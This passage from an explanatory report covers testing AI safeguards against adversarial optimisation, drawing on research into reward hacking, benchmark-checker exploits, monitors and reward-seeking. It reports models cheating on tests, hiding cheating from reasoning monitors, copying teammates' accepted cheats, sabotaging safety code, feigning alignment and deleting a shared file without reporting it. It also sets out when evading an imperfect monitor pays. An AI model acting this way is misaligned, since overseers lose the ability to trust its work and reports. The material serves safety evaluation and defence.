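The rates fall further as the gap widens. They aren't forecasts for real systems, because they come from particular games played by 2025 models. A designer could also improve the overseer's position by changing the rules. Debate did much better than the other three games, but if a reviewer caught the flawed plan only 51.7 percent of the time, the average V would be about −43.

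## Testing whether a safeguard survives adversarial optimisation

A safeguard can fail because one of its assumptions is wrong. An ensemble, for example, needs reward models that make different mistakes, and a review process needs people who can spot the flaw. Ordinary trials rarely test these assumptions, because the worst failures are among outputs that only a strong search would find. Designers therefore have to attack their own safeguards before relying on them. A reasonable procedure has four steps:

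1. Optimise against the proxy, U, harder than anyone plans to in use, while an independent judge estimates the true objective, V.
2. Search directly for outputs that pass the safeguard but that the judge scores badly.
3. Run those outputs through the other safeguards to see whether they all miss the same ones.
4. Change what the system believes its grader wants, and see whether its behaviour follows.

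### Raising the pressure

The first step is modelled on Gao and colleagues' experiments, in which the gold score rose and then fell. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) ran a smaller version with legal questions. They trained the open language model Qwen3-8B on a proxy that counted case citations, legal jargon and words, but did not measure whether the answer was right. During training, the proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the share of correct answers on 320 separate yes-or-no questions fell from 50 to 7.2 percent.

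The model mostly stopped giving the yes or no that the prompt asked for on the last line. The share of responses with such a line fell from 90 to 10.9 percent. The proxy rewarded length well beyond the limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the model wrote longer responses and the limit cut off the answer. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer.

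Detecting the collapse depended heavily on the choice of judge. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a "true reward" of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Their figures imply that its average fell only from about 0.10 before training to 0.03 afterwards, because the model gave far fewer wrong answers as well as far fewer right ones. Someone watching only that number would have missed the collapse. An automatic check on the form of the citations would have missed it too. Every case name they extracted from the trained model's responses passed, but the check didn't test whether the cases existed.

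A good test result shows only that the safeguard withstood the optimiser used in the test. Best-of-n sampling can only choose from what the baseline produces, while reinforcement learning can move towards behaviour the baseline almost never shows. Surviving best-of-n sampling is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard will survive reinforcement learning.

### Searching for high-scoring failures

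An optimiser that maximises U finds the proxy's errors by accident, whereas an attacker can look for them. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports such a search on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. The attackers (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) were told to pass each task's automatic checker without solving the task, and they couldn't see the checker's code.

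The attackers passed the checker in 4,848 runs. A language model classified 75 percent of these as hacks and the rest as honest solutions. The hacks covered 409 tasks, or 22 percent of the total. The researchers inspected the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no false positives. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset built from the same 1,860 tasks, used over 40,000 attempts and a stricter confirmation process, and confirmed hacks in 331 tasks, or 18 percent.

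The remaining tasks withstood three models for about 22 attempts each, but they aren't necessarily secure. The judge would have counted a hack as an honest solution if the hack fooled it too. Because the attackers were told to cheat, the results show which tasks a model can game, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

### Training on the failures

Designers can use the failures they find as training data. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Alexander Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model to write poor answers that a reward model would score highly, then added those answers to the reward model's training data as bad examples. The attack succeeded even against a reward model with 340 billion parameters, and retraining reduced reward hacking. The researchers identified poor answers by a second reward model's low scores instead of asking people, so the method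 did not target mistakes that both models shared.

How much a partial repair helps depends on how hard the system will optimise. In the version of the 1,000-plan example where 50 plans are flawed and all of them score higher than every sound plan, adversarial training might correct the scores of only some of the flawed plans.

| Flawed plans still scoring highly | Best of 10 picks one | Best of 100 picks one | Maximiser picks one |
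|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 99% | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Correcting 49 of the 50 flaws makes best-of-10 sampling about 40 times safer, but does nothing for the maximiser.

Penalising the system for failures can also teach it to hide them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor to read coding agents' written reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, strongly optimised agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it.

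Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains the incentive. An agent earns a reward for completing its mission and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Breaking the rule pays whenever

extra reward from the violation > chance of detection × penalty.

If breaking the rule adds 4 points and the penalty for being caught is 20, the agent gains on average from breaking it as long as the monitor catches fewer than one in five violations. A monitor that catches half of them removes the incentive, but only until the agent learns to break the rule in ways the monitor usually misses. Baum concludes that more training can therefore make a system less safe.

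Designers could raise the penalty to 400 points, so that a violation is worthwhile only if the monitor catches fewer than one in 100. But if the monitor also raises a false alarm on one in 100 honest runs, honest runs lose 4 points on average, as much as the violation gains. Baum's argument is about incentives and doesn't show how often training finds such violations.

### Checking whether safeguards fail together

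Suppose two filters each miss 10 percent of bad outputs. If their errors are independent, only 1 percent get past both. Designers can check for independence by giving both filters the bad outputs from a direct search. If 8 percent get past both, the second filter catches only a fifth of what the first one misses.

Two filters with independent errors don't protect against an optimiser that keeps trying. If each bad output has a 1 percent chance of passing both filters, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one in 100 attempts will pass. Designers should therefore also test the filters on outputs optimised to pass both at once.

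These measurements can go out of date. Wang and colleagues warn that a system and its evaluator often develop shared blind spots when they adapt to each other over repeated rounds of training. Two filters that made different mistakes at the start might make the same ones later.

The comparison also can't reveal an error that the independent judge shares with the filters, because neither would label the output as bad. This is a particular risk when language models from one family act as attacker, filter and judge. Checking facts outside the system, such as whether a cited court case exists, reduces this risk. The US standards agency NIST is similarly cautious about its own search for cheating in past evaluations. Human reviewers confirmed each case of successful cheating, but NIST treats the totals as what its tool detected, not as true rates.

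### How often current models cheat

The best current models rarely cheat in some tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, gives a rate of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

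Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If each scenario had only one variant, there would be 125 runs, and a cheating rate of 0.8 percent would mean cheating in one run. If the same rate held in everyday work, an agent would have a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

Other tests give much higher rates. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1 percent of the time.

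The same model can cheat at very different rates on different benchmarks. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran four models on two existing benchmarks. All four cheated on 78 to 100 percent of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, but on at most 2 percent in EvilGenie. A cheating rate therefore depends heavily on the opportunities a benchmark provides, and a low rate on one benchmark doesn't show that a model is generally trustworthy.

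### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most tests examine one agent at a time, which can also make cheating rates look too low. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on ImpossibleBench problems. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. The rate was 94 percent among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record, compared with 4 percent among those that saw only honest work.

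Agents seem to have read the word "accepted" as permission to cheat. When lone agents with an empty record learned only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see that sentence, 4 cheated. The shared record also showed agents how to cheat, which may explain why many copied cheats that the system had rejected. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

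Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the system accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the teammate's cheat had no label, but 82 percent did when the record marked it as accepted.

The effect varied greatly between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents working on one problem, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

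Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem later in the same conversation (70 percent compared with 32 percent). The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and letting agents see one another's graded work during safety evaluations.

### Does a low rate mean the model learned the intended goal?

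A model may behave well only because it expects a grader to catch any cheating. Tests that just count instances of cheating can't distinguish such a model from an honest one. Meinke (2026), in a December post in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from *reward-seeking*, which means working out what would earn reward and then doing it. The CoastRunners agent hacked its reward without any idea of what a reward was. A model seeks reward without hacking it if it could fake a test result but refrains because a grader would probably notice.

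Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a way to measure reward-seeking. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, graders reward completing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. If the copies then behave differently, each in line with its graders' supposed wishes, the model is sensitive to what it thinks earns reward.

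The documents must name a second authority as well as the grader. Early versions of the test failed because they described only the grader's preference, and a model that aimed to help users could infer that users shared it. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is also not enough, because capable models may recognise a test and choose the answer they predict the evaluators want. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one each to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership, and the test identified each model's target correctly.

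They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the work.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when graders rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when graders rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

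The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed graders rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test could have made the late version look like an improvement.

The versions had no safety training and o3 is now an old model, so these figures don't describe a released product. The test can also miss reward-seeking if a model doesn't recall the invented facts while it works. It can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

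The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it in the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, and did not find it. But Helff and colleagues had found that Olmo 3 regularly used shortcuts to pass the checks on their train puzzles. If both results hold, a model can learn to exploit checkers without reasoning about what its grader wants.

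### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, provides a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. One such pressure may come from varied training tasks. The post *Physics of RL* hypothesises that greater variety makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because reward-seeking works in many environments.

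Suppose training consists of a million updates spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind can be strengthened by 100,000 updates, while a strategy that helps with all ten can be strengthened by all million. With 1,000 kinds of task, the specialised habit can be strengthened by only 1,000 updates, so the general strategy's advantage grows from tenfold to a thousandfold. In the post's toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at the start. This result holds only if what a model learns in one environment carries over to others.

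Doing what the user intends is also a general strategy, and it gets as much reward as reward-seeking wherever the grader rewards the intended work. Task variety alone therefore doesn't favour reward-seeking. Reward-seeking has an advantage on tasks with faulty graders, and the direct search of agent benchmarks found exploitable checkers in about one task in five.

Learning to exploit such graders can lead to wider misbehaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic used in training. The model learned to cheat, and also began to cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be aligned. When asked to work on a safety project's code, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 percent of the time. Safety training with ordinary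 chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent, although the model still cheated almost every time. A likely explanation is that cheating with permission doesn't teach a model to act against people's wishes. Højmark and colleagues call the remedy partial and cite later work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour.

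### How far clearer wording helps

Sometimes a model seems to cheat because its instructions are ambiguous. In November 2026, Hoang repeated a test by Dean Valentine in which GPT-6 Astra plays chess against a very strong program (*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, 2026). The prompt described the game as an evaluation of "your ability to play chess", and only a win counted. Astra used the chess engine Stockfish in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final reports.

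Hoang then linked the phrase "your own ability" to a file that defined it as what the model could work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. Astra didn't use the engine in any of the next five games and lost them all. Neither prompt explicitly banned the engine. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability, so the first result doesn't show that Astra knowingly broke a rule. That seems fair, although Astra didn't mention the engine, which leaves some doubt.

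Five games are too few to show that the problem has gone, because a model that used the engine in 40 percent of games would still have about an 8 percent chance of not using it in any of the five. Hoang also tried 41 wordings and retested the best five in ten new games each. The model used the engine in one game of ten when asked about its "own reasoning" instead of its "ability", and in three of ten when a linked definition read "Your own knowledge".

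Brendan Long, commenting on the post, pointed out that Hoang could try different wordings and see which worked. Someone using an AI for real work needs to know in advance that it will do what they intend.

Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench measures how much that advance knowledge helps. Roth and colleagues took 89 command-line tasks and added a folder called "admin" containing the solution and the tests. Software recorded every time an agent opened these files. The agents received either no warning or one of four increasingly specific warnings.

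| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid a possible information leak | Don't open solution or test files | Don't read the "admin" folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

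For four of the models, the general warning cut the rate roughly in half, and naming the folder nearly eliminated the behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with the general warning than with no warning. In one run, GLM-5.2 took the last instruction literally and reasoned that it could run the scripts in the folder as long as it didn't read them.

The rates count all access equally, though some cases are less serious. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them.

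### Known and unknown gaps

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic, because designers usually don't know which exploit a system will find. With that warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 15.9 percent of runs. When the instructions named the files, the rate fell to zero. The model obeyed that specific instruction, but the software recorded access only to those files, so the result doesn't show whether the model stopped looking for other shortcuts. Similarly, after designers fix a checker against a known exploit, repeating that exploit doesn't show whether others still work.

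Designers can estimate how many flaws they haven't found by having two teams search separately. Suppose the first team finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws. Since it found 30, the total is probably about 60. The teams found 50 different flaws between them, so about ten probably remain undiscovered. But if some flaws are easier to find than others, both teams will tend to find the same ones, and the estimate will be too low.

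A safer approach is to search much harder in testing than in use. Suppose that designers inspect 300 plans, each chosen by best-of-100 sampling, and find no flaws. They can then be about 95 percent confident that best-of-100 picks a flawed plan less than 1 percent of the time. If flawed plans always outscore sound ones, best-of-10 would pick one less than about 0.1 percent of the time. The designers don't need to know in advance what the flaws are, as long as they can recognise them and the plans in use come from the same baseline as those in the test.
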